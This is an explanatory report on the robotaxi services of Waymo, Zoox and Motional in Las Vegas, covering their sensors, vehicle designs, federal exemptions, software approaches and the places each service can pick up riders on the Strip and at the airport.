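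Each type of sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. Only the cameras detect colour, so the system depends on them for traffic lights, brake lights and signs, but glare and darkness can degrade the picture. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as during the day. The computer can build a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings from many thousands of timed laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it directly measures how fast an object is approaching, and it works through rain, fog and dust that would scatter a laser. The microphones can pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

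If a pedestrian steps off the kerb at night in front of a giant casino screen, the camera may capture little more than a dark shape against the glare. Lidar can still measure the person's outline and distance, and radar can help determine how fast the gap is closing. A system that combines all three is much more likely to recognise the person in time than one that uses the camera alone.

Waymo says that the sensors' fields of view overlap all around the vehicle and reach up to 500 metres, a distance a car covers in about 25 seconds at 45 mph. The range matters less on the Strip, where a bus or a crowd at a crossing can block the view at a much shorter distance.

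A computer in the trunk combines the sensor data. In *A look under our trunk* (2026), Waymo says this computer turns raw sensor data into driving commands with "deterministic, low-latency performance", meaning it has to respond quickly and in a predictable amount of time. At 35 mph a car travels about five feet in a tenth of a second, so even an occasional late response would not be good enough.

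Raw sensor data first goes to chips that Waymo designed solely to clean up the signals and then merge the feeds from the 13 cameras, the lidars and the radars, a step called sensor fusion. TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis* put the chips' combined capacity at more than 1,000 trillion operations a second.

Part of the cleaning is temporal denoising, which removes the speckles a camera produces in poor light. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, the software compares each frame with the ones just before and after it. A speckle that appears in only one frame is probably noise, because a real object such as a cyclist would appear in all of them.

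The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* explains that these chips prepare data for the main machine-learning system, correcting the impression from some coverage that they drive the car. The computer also contains more conventional general-purpose processors and graphics chips. The liquid cooling system of the vehicle's battery also cools all this hardware.

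Waymo claims that the new sensors see further and in more detail than the old set, even though there are fewer of them. This is technically plausible. The main camera has a 17-megapixel sensor, and one sharp camera can replace several weaker ones that each covered part of the same view. Lidar has also become much cheaper across the industry over the past five years. But fewer sensors can also mean fewer spares if one fails or gets dirty, and the comparison between the two generations comes from Waymo itself.

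Waymo's experience is also only indirect evidence for the Ojai. CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) reprinted the February text in which Waymo introduced the new system and cited nearly 200 million driverless miles. Cars with earlier hardware must have driven practically all of those miles, since the sixth generation was only then starting to operate without a specialist. Much of what Waymo learned surely carries over, because the company trained and tested its software on those miles. But it will take years of driving the Ojais to establish how well the new sensors perform in desert heat and dust.

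The new generation's clearest advantage is cost. Waymo is aiming for hardware that costs less than $20,000 per vehicle, according to Electrek. At that price, equipping all 1,000 vehicles that Nevada allows would cost under $20 million, not counting the vans themselves.

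## What does Zoox offer in Las Vegas?

Zoox sells rides in a small electric vehicle with four passenger seats and no place for a driver. As of mid-November 2026, the service ran daily from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m., with stops along the Strip, at the airport, and in Downtown and the neighbouring Arts District. Its rides were free for the first 11 months because the vehicle did not meet federal equipment rules. Zoox now has federal permission for thousands of vehicles and a Nevada permit for 100.

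### From five stops to Downtown

Zoox arrived in Las Vegas in 2019 and expanded its testing there in 2023, according to Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). In 2023 it also began offering rides in its driverless vehicle to employees and selected guests (Fortune, 2025).

Anyone could ride Zoox's free service when it opened on 10 September 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. A Nevada Transportation Authority spokeswoman told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the agency had given Zoox interim authority for free trips only. Zoox had about 50 vehicles across Las Vegas and San Francisco, most of them in Nevada, according to Value the Markets' *Amazon's Zoox launches its robotaxi service in Las Vegas*.

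Riders chose from a list of stops, so the number of stops mattered more than the size of the service area. Five stops make only 10 possible pairs, while 20 would make 190, so adding a few hotels can make this kind of service much more useful.

Zoox's first big extension came in March 2026, when it announced stops at the Las Vegas Convention Center and most of the major Strip hotels, according to Particle's *Zoox Expands SF and Vegas Service, Sets Austin and Miami Rollouts*. It began offering paid rides on 10 August and airport trips on 3 September. Zoox also added T-Mobile Arena and the Sphere, a large entertainment venue.

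Zoox added Downtown and the Arts District to its Las Vegas service area on 12 November, according to Focal News' *Zoox Robotaxis Roll Into Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). A later Focal News article dated the announcement to 15 November, but the first article had already appeared by then. The expansion gives Zoox an advantage over Waymo, which left Downtown out at launch. Four days after the expansion, Zoox also joined the Uber app, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026).

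### How many vehicles, riders and miles?

Zoox publishes combined totals for all its cities, so they show only roughly how busy it is in Las Vegas. The company passed 1 million driverless miles in late 2025, according to Electrek's *Zoox expands current service area and is bringing its purpose-built robotaxi* (2026). By March 2026 it had driven nearly 2 million miles and carried more than 350,000 riders, according to a Zoox text reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026). Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) put the distance at more than 3 million miles in early August. Focal News gave the same figure in November, when it was probably out of date.

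The number of riders is less clear. Oitzman (2026), in *Zoox unveils production-ready robotaxi for U.S. expansion*, reported more than half a million on 4 August, while Axios reported nearly 1 million a day later. The lower figure may be older. But if the higher one is right, Zoox carried some 600,000 people between March and August while driving only a little over 1 million miles, far more riders per mile than before. Fuller vehicles, shorter trips or a change in how Zoox counts riders could explain some of that increase.

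The fleet size is better documented. Zoox had 105 of its vehicles in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). A July recall covered the same number, according to NHTSA's letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026). Popa's count of about 50 in Las Vegas in August would be roughly half the fleet. Zoox has since brought an updated model to the city, but it did not immediately say how many vehicles it would add for the new Downtown area.

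### The vehicle

The Zoox vehicle is 12 feet long, about three feet shorter than Motional's Ioniq 5. It has a motor at each end and all four wheels steer, so it can travel equally well in either direction, as Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era* reported when Zoox first showed it in 2020. It can leave a cramped hotel driveway by reversing direction, where an ordinary car would need a three-point turn. The two benches face each other, so two of the four passengers always ride backwards.

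A vehicle with two fronts can confuse people outside it, since pedestrians normally use a car's shape to judge which way it will move. Zoox uses reflectors that change colour to show which end is currently the front, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

The vehicle has sensors at all four corners, and each corner has a 270-degree field of view. The vehicle's body blocks the remaining 90 degrees, which face a different direction at each corner, so a distant object is in view from three corners at once unless something else is in the way. If the sensors at one corner fail, the object is still in view from at least two others. The overlap is smaller close to the vehicle, where the body blocks more of the view.

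The Next Web (2026) reported that Zoox's robotaxi has 40 camera, radar, lidar and infrared sensors. The infrared sensors are the main difference from the Waymo Driver as Waymo describes it. They detect heat from people and animals at long wavelengths, so they don't depend on headlights or street lamps. They are probably least useful on summer evenings in Las Vegas, when the pavement can be about as warm as a person.

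Zoox calibrates all these sensors together at the factory, where each vehicle sits on a rotating platform while it collects data, according to Automotive World. If a camera and a lidar were even slightly misaligned, the software could place the same cyclist in two positions.

### What the design gains and what it costs

Zoox saved space by leaving out the steering wheel, pedals and driver's seat, which a converted production car keeps but doesn't need on a driverless trip. That let it fit four people into a very short vehicle. Zoox could also design the crash protection around seats that face each other, with airbags that wrap around the passengers and keep them apart.

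The battery also suits a taxi better than a private car. Zoox said in 2020 that it held 133 kWh, enough for 16 hours between charges. The Las Vegas service now runs 21 hours a day, so even by that figure, a vehicle working the whole day would have to charge at least once during service hours. In July, air conditioning would probably make it need to charge sooner.

Zoox's vehicle design makes testing harder. Waymo and Motional can put a safety operator at the wheel of the same model that later carries passengers, but Zoox cannot. It therefore also tests with Toyota Highlanders, which have safety drivers and carry its radar and lidar, Fortune reported. The drivers can intervene while Zoox tests its software, but a Highlander differs from the Zoox vehicle in shape and handling.

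A stranded Zoox vehicle is also harder to move than a converted car, which an employee can get in and drive away. When NHTSA (2025) first allowed the vehicle to carry the public under an exemption, it required Zoox to have staff available who could go to any vehicle and take control of it. Staff could drive it remotely for short tasks such as recovering or repositioning it, but not as a normal way of carrying passengers.

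Zoox has to do almost everything itself, including designing and building the vehicle, running the depots and dealing with customers, whereas Waymo and Uber increasingly rely on partners. Axios judged that this could bring higher profits later but gives Zoox more things to get right. One of them, certification, delayed its first paid ride by years.

### Why Zoox could not charge fares

In the US, the manufacturer certifies that a new car meets every applicable federal standard. The government does not approve the car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can investigate once it is on the road. Zoox certified its vehicle this way in July 2022, although the vehicle had none of the usual driver's controls.

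NHTSA doubted the claim from the start. It ordered Zoox to explain the claim in September 2022 and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), its closing summary of the case. In 2024, three NHTSA employees visited a Zoox site in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape, and found apparent breaches of eight standards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The vehicle had no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windscreen wipers or defoggers.

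The dispute was partly about the purpose of such rules, since wipers clear the view for a driver and a Zoox has none. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards. It pointed out that NHTSA had accepted that a driver's seat and some manual controls were unnecessary, which left the status of the others open to argument. That is a fair point about how the rules were drafted, but Zoox had taken a large risk by relying on it. NHTSA called the company "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicle itself when it could have asked for an exemption.

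Zoox relented in June 2025 and applied for an exemption. NHTSA granted it on 4 August 2025 and closed the inquiry. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met the federal standards. This first exemption was for demonstrations and barred Zoox from charging fares for rides in the vehicles, so the public launch five weeks later had to be free.

To charge for rides, Zoox needed a second exemption under a different section of the law. It applied on 22 August 2025, before its free service opened. In December, the company still expected to start charging in Las Vegas in early 2026, according to *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* (Gerut, 2025). But NHTSA asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle and did not invite public comments until March 2026, in the Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From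 Various Requirements* (2026). The agency received 120 comments.

NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July 2026, and the exemption took effect the next day, which is why press reports gave two dates. The demonstration exemption had only five days left.

| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 4 August 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Fares | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Vehicles | Individually listed, with at most 50 running at once to begin with | Up to 2,500 in each 12 months |
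| End date | 4 August 2026 | 31 July 2028 |

The regulation had allowed commercial exemptions only for vehicles built after the approval, according to *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley Austin. On the day it approved Zoox's application, NHTSA also issued a rule that extended the exemptions to existing vehicles. This mattered for Las Vegas because Zoox could not otherwise have charged for rides in its 105 existing vehicles. The company started charging 11 days later.

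### What NHTSA decided

The commercial exemption covers parts of eight standards on defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, protection from interior impacts, window glass and crash protection. NHTSA (2026) granted it on the ground that full compliance would keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every rule. The vehicle has no brake pedal, for example, but that need not make it any worse at stopping.

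This decision is weaker evidence about how well the vehicle drives than passengers might assume. According to Axios, NHTSA wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated system that replaces a human driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. Most robotaxis converted from conventional cars don't get this review because they already meet the equipment standards and need no exemption.

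NHTSA used the exemption to impose conditions on how the vehicles operate. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Zoox must tell the agency about crashes and inappropriate stops on roads, and that its remote operators must all be in the United States. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* adds that trained remote assistants must be available at all times, that Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases, and that NHTSA can order every vehicle off the road if it sees an imminent danger. The agency can also widen or tighten the operating limits through documents called Operational Authorizations, without reopening the whole exemption.

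The 2025 letter, which NHTSA partly redacted, gives a better idea of what such supervision involves day to day. Zoox had to report a crash within one business day. It had five business days to report a vehicle that had stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not continue without outside help. Each month, it also had to report every unplanned intervention by a remote assistant, every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds, and any braking harder than 0.5 g, a rate that would stop a car from 45 mph in about four seconds. These monthly measurements are useful because a robotaxi can drive badly for a long time without hitting anything.

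The letter barred the vehicles from faster roads, although The Next Web reported their top speed as 75 mph. The letter also banned driving in winds or repeated gusts above 25 mph, or on roads obscured by sand. Las Vegas is often windy, especially in spring. Baker Donelson confirmed that the 2026 conditions still forbid driving in adverse weather. If the same wind limit applies, wind could interrupt the service more often than rain does.

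The 2025 letter also excluded children under eight and required anyone under 18 to travel with an adult. Baker Donelson summarised the 2026 rule as a ban on unaccompanied children under eight, which would be much looser, so parents may want to check Zoox's current terms before relying on that summary.

### What riders have found

Most of what is known about riding in a Zoox comes from the company, and much of it must be inferred from the changes Zoox has made. In March 2026, in response to rider feedback, it introduced a new system for estimating arrival times and began showing estimates before booking. The early estimates were presumably not precise enough. Seeing the wait before booking also helps people choose between a free Zoox and a taxi at the kerb.

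Riders also seem to have complained about comfort. In June, Zoox announced more padding and a more curved shape for the seats and headrests, again citing riders' comments. It also added a speaker and microphone to the door so people outside can talk with its support staff, which should help a rider who can't get in or a police officer who needs the vehicle moved. The updated model that reached Las Vegas by November also has a lighter interior.

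None of this shows how long people wait on a Saturday night or how direct the routes are. Zoox has apparently not published average waiting times for Las Vegas. Free rides would be a poor guide to the paid service anyway, because people will accept a longer wait and a less direct route when the trip costs nothing.

### How far Zoox can expand in the city

Zoox says its factory in Hayward, California, could eventually build more than 10,000 vehicles a year. Its nearer target is up to 100 a week. At that rate, it would reach the federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year in 25 weeks and the Nevada permit's limit of 100 in one week. Zoox had about 50 vehicles in Las Vegas in August, so it could roughly double its fleet there before needing a larger state permit, unless it could rely on Uber's.

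Zoox will also have to split its new vehicles between Las Vegas and other cities. It operates in San Francisco, Austin and Miami, and Technopolis News reported that the company planned to start in Los Angeles before the end of 2026, at first for employees, family and friends.

Zoox's federal exemption expires in July 2028, but the company may not need another. Sidley noted that NHTSA is revising all eight of the standards involved. The agency expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. If the new rules allow vehicles without a driver's controls, the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year would also no longer apply to Zoox.

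## How did Motional reach driverless service on Uber?

Motional opened fully driverless rides to Uber's Las Vegas customers on 2 December 2026, almost three years after missing its original target of 2023. In the meantime, it lost the financial backing of one of its two founders, cut about 40% of its staff, stopped carrying the public for about two years and rebuilt its driving software before resuming service with a handful of cars.

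### Early rides and a missed target

Motional's Las Vegas operation began before the company existed, when Aptiv, an automotive technology company, ran self-driving cars there for customers of Lyft, Uber's main US competitor. Aptiv counted more than 60,000 of these rides. In 2020 Aptiv and Hyundai founded Motional as an equal joint venture worth $4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). The Lyft service ran from 2018 to 2023 and carried more than 100,000 riders, according to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026).

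The company first tested cars with an empty driver's seat on public roads in February 2021, also in Las Vegas. Few companies had got that far. Motional (2021) announced that hundreds of employees had spent more than 100,000 hours on the safety evaluation. The company needed nearly six more years to turn these tests into a service that any Uber customer could use.

In 2022 Motional introduced the Ioniq 5 to the public, at first through Lyft. Karl Iagnemma, then its chief executive, said in Motional's announcement that the company was "on track to deliver a fully driverless service next year". That October Motional and Uber announced a ten-year partnership, according to Autocar's *Uber launches Level Four self-driving taxis in Las Vegas*. The partnership covered passengers and deliveries. Motional's cars had already been delivering meals for Uber Eats in Santa Monica, California, since May.

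Uber customers in Las Vegas could ride in Motional cars from 7 December 2022, with a safety operator at the wheel. The companies aimed to open a driverless service to the public in 2023 and to expand to Los Angeles later, according to Motional (2022).

In a 2023 trial, Motional gave some fully driverless rides on Uber to passengers it had selected beforehand, according to its safety assessment. The Next Web, however, wrote that all the early pilot rides had an operator on board, and TechSpot described December 2026 as the first time the two companies had offered Uber passengers rides with nobody at the wheel. Motional's account is more specific and probably right, but ordinary customers never got the service they had been promised for 2023.

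Accounts of the pilots also differ on what Motional's total of 130,000 covers. Uber described the total as autonomous rides in its March 2026 announcement, while Motional counts rides and deliveries together in its safety assessment. Motional's version is more plausible, because the company completed thousands of meal deliveries before its delivery programme ended in 2024.

### The crisis of 2024

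Early in 2024, Aptiv announced it would put no more money into Motional. It cited the high cost of bringing robotaxis to market and doubts about when they would make a profit, The Next Web reported. Aptiv expected its share of Motional's losses to reduce its results by about $340 million that year.

Hyundai stepped in with $923 million, which reports usually round to $1 billion. Only about half of it, $475 million, went to Motional. Hyundai spent the other $448 million buying part of Aptiv's stake, which left Hyundai with about 85% of Motional's common shares and Aptiv with 15%.

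The rescue came with about 550 job cuts across Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, California and Massachusetts. Motional also halted all commercial rides and deliveries and shelved its plans for a second-generation driverless service. Stopping the rides made some financial sense, because a robotaxi with a safety operator has the labour cost of an ordinary taxi and the equipment cost of a driverless one. But it left Motional with no paying passengers to learn from while Waymo was adding cities.

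Motional used the pause to work on its technology. In January 2025, it reported that its robotaxis had driven themselves at 75 mph on Hyundai's proving grounds (Motional, 2025). Late that year, it set up a supervised service for its own employees in Las Vegas and resumed driving without anyone at the wheel. Laura Major, who now leads the company, took a driverless ride there in December 2025, which she describes in *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026). Public rides restarted on 13 March 2026, again with safety operators.

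### A different way of building the software

The cars that returned in March had what Major called an "all-new AI-first autonomous driving system". It relies more heavily on neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples instead of following rules that engineers have written. Major's main explanation for the change was that Motional wanted to be able to expand at a lower cost.

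Self-driving cars have traditionally used a chain of separate modules. To see the weakness of this design, suppose a robotaxi enters a casino's rideshare zone, where a shuttle van has stopped ahead with its side door half open. There is room to pass, but a passenger is about to step out.

In the modular design, the perception module first turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, including the van, each with its type, size, position and speed. The prediction module then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Since the van is stationary, it will probably stay where it is. Finally, the planning module chooses a path and speed that take the car past the van with the usual gap.

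The half-open door may have been clear in the camera image, but if the list has no place for it, the prediction and planning modules can't account for it. Engineers can add categories for open doors, people reaching for luggage, and drivers walking around to the boot. But they have to think of each case themselves, and there are many such cases in casino driveways.

An end-to-end system learns the whole task at once, from sensor data to driving path. In training, the network proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the training program measures how far this differs from a good one, such as the path a skilled human driver took. The program then traces the error back through the network and slightly adjusts each stage. If the human drivers usually slowed down and moved over beside vans with open doors, a network that ignores doors will keep making errors. Over many examples, the adjustments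 make its early stages sensitive to doors, even though nobody programmed it to detect them.

This could also explain the saving Major meant. A company entering a new city with a modular system may have to write and tune rules for local driving habits. With a learned system, it can train on recordings collected there, which still costs money but needs less hand-written code.

However, an end-to-end network's mistakes are harder to explain. When a modular car passes the van too closely, engineers can check whether perception missed the van, prediction misjudged it or planning left too little room. With an end-to-end network, they may have only millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Retraining the network to fix one mistake can also change how it behaves elsewhere, and it may do badly in situations that its training examples hardly cover.

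Motional has published research on both problems. It worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop the Concept-Wrapper Network, a method for making such networks easier for people to interpret. It has also released nuReasoning, a free dataset of rare driving situations that Motional says is intended to teach systems to reason about them. Neither release shows how well the Las Vegas cars handle a half-open door.

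Motional's public descriptions are also too general to show how far it has moved towards a single network. Its technical articles discuss "end-to-end" learning and "Large Driving Models", and one describes a unified model for tracking many objects at once. Yet the 2026 safety assessment still describes a sequence in which the system combines the sensor data, classifies and tracks objects, predicts their movements and then plans a path. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can keep recognisable stages and train them together, which is probably close to what Motional does.

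### What happens before an update reaches the road

Motional makes and tests new versions of its software every day. Promising ones become release candidates, and the best candidate goes through a longer set of tests before it can drive without an operator, as Motional explains in the assessment.

Most of the testing happens in simulation. In one kind, engineers create an artificial scene and vary it, for instance by having the passenger step out of the van a second earlier or by hiding the door behind another car. This lets them test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. In the other kind, called resimulation, they replay an event that a Motional car recorded on the road and check how the new software would have responded.

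A replay is realistic because the event really happened, but the other drivers in the recording were reacting to what the car did at the time. If the new software brakes much earlier, the driver behind might have braked too, and the recording can't show whether they would have. A simple replay therefore proves less as the new software's driving departs further from the old software's.

Each major release is tested in simulation on the equivalent of 15 years of driving. Motional's assessment doesn't define a year, but 15 years would be roughly 200,000 miles for a typical American driver. The company's later *Safety Drives Us* fits that estimate, as it mentions resimulation against "hundreds of thousands of driving miles". That is a modest amount for a fleet. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026.

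Engineers also test the software on the same type of hardware the car uses, feeding it simulated data (hardware-in-the-loop testing), and in real cars on closed courses. Motional's Safety Review Board, made up of senior staff from across the company, makes the final decision on driverless operation. Outside organisations have also reviewed the safety case, including Uber, which has an interest in the service starting.

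By the time of the driverless launch, Motional had driven more than 2.6 million supervised test miles on public roads. About 1 million of its autonomous miles were in Las Vegas, where its cars have dealt with dense crowds of pedestrians and sandstorms. But the company has used several generations of vehicles, and some of its driving predates the software it rebuilt after 2024. Motional's published totals don't separate out the current system's miles, which would be the most useful number for a passenger.

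### Backups on the road

Motional's car has automatic emergency braking that works independently of the main driving system, with its own sensors and controls, and can brake if the car is about to hit something in front. If the main software made an error about the van and steered the car straight at it, this second system could still stop the car. It would help less if a passenger stepped into the car's side.

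The steering, brakes, computers and power supply all have backups too. Two separate controllers monitor the connection between the driving system and the car. When they or other monitors detect a serious fault, the car performs a "minimal risk maneuver", which can range from a controlled stop to braking as hard as it can. The right choice depends on the fault and the surroundings, since a sudden stop on a busy road is also dangerous.

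Motional's remote workers can advise a car but can't drive it. The software checks whether a suggestion is safe and can request a different one. A poor mobile connection can delay help, but it doesn't affect steering because no one steers the car remotely. Autocar reported in 2022 that an operator could "remotely control" a car to guide it past roadworks or flooding. Either Motional has since changed its approach or the report used the phrase loosely.

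### Why an ordinary car has an easier path

Motional's robotaxi looks much like the Ioniq 5 that Hyundai sells to the public, apart from its sensors. It has more than 30 sensors, according to Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). Hyundai builds the cars at its innovation centre in Singapore, on a dedicated assembly line where the sensors are installed and calibrated.

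The car also keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, which avoided the kind of long dispute Zoox had with federal regulators. Equipment such as a brake pedal meets federal requirements even if nobody uses it, so the manufacturer could certify the robotaxi in the usual way. Installing the automated equipment on the production line also helps, because the manufacturer can check the finished robotaxi against the standards instead of modifying a certified car and then making sure it still complies.

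The controls were also useful during development, when safety operators could take over with the wheel or pedals, switch off automated driving with a button on the steering wheel, or stop the car with a red emergency button.

On a driverless trip, though, passengers can reach the same controls. Motional says the system ignores unauthorised inputs, displays a warning and can stop the car. Remote staff can then send a field team or contact the police. Zoox's car avoids this problem because it has no steering wheel.

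Hyundai often cites the Ioniq 5's crash ratings: five stars from NHTSA and the Top Safety Pick+ award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. Hong (2026), in *현대차그룹 모셔널, 라스베이거스서 우버로 '완전 무인' 로보택시 영업 개시*, specifies that these ratings apply to the production model on which Motional bases the robotaxi. The ratings suggest that the car protects its occupants well in a crash, but they aren't evidence of how often Motional's software will get into one.

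### Inside the car

Passengers can change the temperature and fan speed on touchscreens facing the rear seats. The screens and recorded messages are available in English, Spanish, French and Korean. Korean is probably included partly because of Hyundai, but it will also be useful to visitors. Passengers can listen to iHeartRadio without advertisements, including a themed station called Robotaxi Radio, according to Dnistran.

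The car checks that the doors are closed and the seat belts are fastened before it leaves and throughout the trip. If someone opens a door while the car is moving, it stops as soon as it safely can. A system also monitors the cabin during the whole trip. Passengers can contact a person for help through the screen or the Uber app, and the screen reminds them to take their belongings at the end.

### The service at its driverless start

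Dnistran writes that the December service has pickup zones at Strip casinos, Downtown venues and "popular shopping and community districts". Passengers on the Strip still have to use designated points, as Hong reported.

The companies gave more detail in March than in December. The March list included the Westgate, a large casino hotel just east of the Strip, and the Town Square shopping district. Reports of the driverless launch don't name Town Square, but they mention shopping districts, so it is probably still in the service area. In March, Major referred to hundreds of pickup and drop-off locations Downtown and in the shopping areas. The cars can serve that many because they stop at the kerb.

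Motional's driverless trips apparently stay off highways, despite the 75 mph tests. Driving fast is much easier on an empty proving ground than on Interstate 15, where other cars merge and change lanes and stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous. The airport also isn't among the places the companies named.

The small size of the fleet will affect most Uber customers more than the limits of the service area. Dnistran reported that Motional started with "a handful" of driverless cars, and the company has not published an exact number. Five cars, each completing two trips an hour, would provide 100 rides over the service's ten hours a day. Uber's Las Vegas customers could easily request rides for weeks without being offered a driverless car. The state permit held by Uber's subsidiary Aviari allows far more cars.

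Motional told Dnistran that it aims to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026. That total includes cars for testing and development, so not all of them will carry Uber passengers in Las Vegas. Motional has no clear date for driverless rides in Pittsburgh, and Major declined to name the next cities for the service, according to TechSpot.

On 3 December, the day after the launch, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, admitted to reporters in South Korea that the group's self-driving technology trails that of Tesla and of Chinese cars. Nam reported that Chung blamed slow cooperation between hardware and software developers, who had taken time to reconcile their ways of thinking. Chung expects Hyundai to catch up in about two years, and expects organisations such as NHTSA and the research firm J.D. Power to begin evaluating autonomous vehicles at around the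 same time.

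## Which parts of the Strip and the airport can each service reach?

All three services cover much of the Strip on a map, but each can stop only where road rules and landowners allow. Waymo offers rides to any destination inside its service area. Zoox runs between named stops that apparently skip much of the central Strip, and Motional uses the resorts' ordinary ride-hailing zones. Waymo and Zoox serve Harry Reid International Airport, but Motional did not when its driverless rides began in December.

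### Why the cars can't stop just anywhere

Clark County restricts stopping on Las Vegas Boulevard, where one car loading suitcases can hold up a lane, so taxis and ride-hailing drivers turn into the resorts' private driveways. Taxis and valet parking often get the space nearest the lobby, while the ride-hailing zone may be at the side of the building or in a garage.

Robotaxi companies have had to fit into this arrangement. When Zoox opened to the public in 2025, it used each destination's ride-hailing zone, according to The Robot Report. InsideEVs noted that riders therefore couldn't hail a car from any spot or get out right in front of the place they were visiting. Robotaxi riders should expect to stay in the car until the approved stop, even if it passes the right door on the way, whereas a human driver might let them out at a red light.

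The ride-hailing zone can also be a long walk from a hotel room. A guest in one of the biggest resorts may have to take a lift down a tower, cross the casino floor and follow signs through a shopping arcade. This matters most for Motional's riders, because Uber gives them seven minutes to board, enough time to walk about a third of a mile at an ordinary pace. A guest who waits upstairs until the app shows the car has arrived could easily miss it, so it is safer to walk most of the way before requesting a ride.

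The roads between the stops are less of a constraint. On a 2025 trip from Resorts World to Topgolf, behind the MGM Grand, a Zoox robotaxi took Las Vegas Boulevard to Harmon Avenue and then went south on Koval Lane, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox Las Vegas robotaxi*. Koval Lane runs behind the resorts on the eastern side of the Strip. A robotaxi can therefore avoid some of the Boulevard's traffic, but it may not be allowed to stop at many of the hotels it passes.

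### Zoox's stops and the gap between them

The travel blog Las Vegas Then and Now has the fullest list of Zoox's stops in *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*, which is recent enough to include the airport. From south to north, the resorts listed are Mandalay Bay, Luxor, Excalibur, MGM Grand, New York-New York, Aria, Bellagio, Wynn, Resorts World and Fontainebleau. The other stops are Topgolf, the Sphere, the Fashion Show mall, the Las Vegas Convention Center and AREA15, an entertainment complex west of the Strip.

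Zoox's list has no stop on the Boulevard between Bellagio and the Fashion Show mall, a stretch that includes Caesars Palace, the Flamingo, Harrah's and The Venetian. It does include the Sphere, but that is well back from the Boulevard, behind The Venetian. A visitor staying at the Flamingo would probably have to walk to Bellagio, on the other side of the road, to catch a Zoox.

The pattern depends more on which company runs each resort than on how hard the streets are to drive. MGM Resorts runs seven of the ten resorts on the list. Its main rival, Caesars Entertainment, runs much of the central Strip but none of the listed resorts. Zoox's cars already drive past the Caesars properties, so its software can presumably handle that part of the road. The more likely obstacle is the lack of permission to stop or of a good enough place to do so.

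The blog's list leaves out T-Mobile Arena, which Fox Business named as a destination in September, and the Downtown stops Zoox added in November. Zoox may have added other stops, so only the map in its app reliably shows whether it serves a particular hotel.

### What the resort agreements give riders

In November, Uber and Zoox announced a multi-year agreement with MGM Resorts that made them the rideshare and robotaxi partners for its Las Vegas properties. According to Technopolis News, the companies will work on pickup and drop-off points and on signs to help riders find the cars. Since Zoox already stopped at seven MGM resorts, the main benefit at first will probably be stops that are easier to find. Better-placed stops could also save riders several minutes of walking on a trip that may take only ten minutes.

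It is unclear whether the MGM agreement is exclusive. If it is, Waymo could have trouble getting good stops at some of the largest hotels on the Strip. It is also unclear how much the agreement helps Motional. Uber is itself a partner and sends Motional's cars to its customers, so those cars could in principle use any new Uber zones. But none of the stops Uber named for Motional in March was at an MGM resort.

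In May 2025, Resorts World Las Vegas made Zoox its "official robotaxi partner", the first such agreement between a robotaxi company and a Las Vegas resort (Resorts World Las Vegas, 2025). Zoox got a branded pickup and drop-off point, which PhocusWire placed at the main casino entrance, an excellent location for a ride-hailing company. The official title may do little to exclude other robotaxi services, however.

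But Zoox isn't the only service with pickup space at the resort. In August 2026, Lyft (2026) announced a five-year extension of its own agreement as the resort's "Official Rideshare Partner", with dedicated zones on the property. Motional's cars, which riders book through Lyft's biggest competitor, Uber, have used a rideshare zone there since March. Zoox's title gives its riders a convenient, clearly marked place to board, but it hasn't kept out a rival robotaxi.

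Local radio station 96.3 KKLZ described Zoox as the designated ride-hailing service at AREA15, an entertainment complex, with a dedicated place for pickups and drop-offs (*Zoox Teams Up With AREA15 to Launch Exclusive Driverless Taxi Service*, 2025). "Exclusive" could mean that Zoox is the only official partner or that other companies' cars are not allowed to stop there. The first reading is more likely, since the complex has little reason to turn away customers who arrive by other means.

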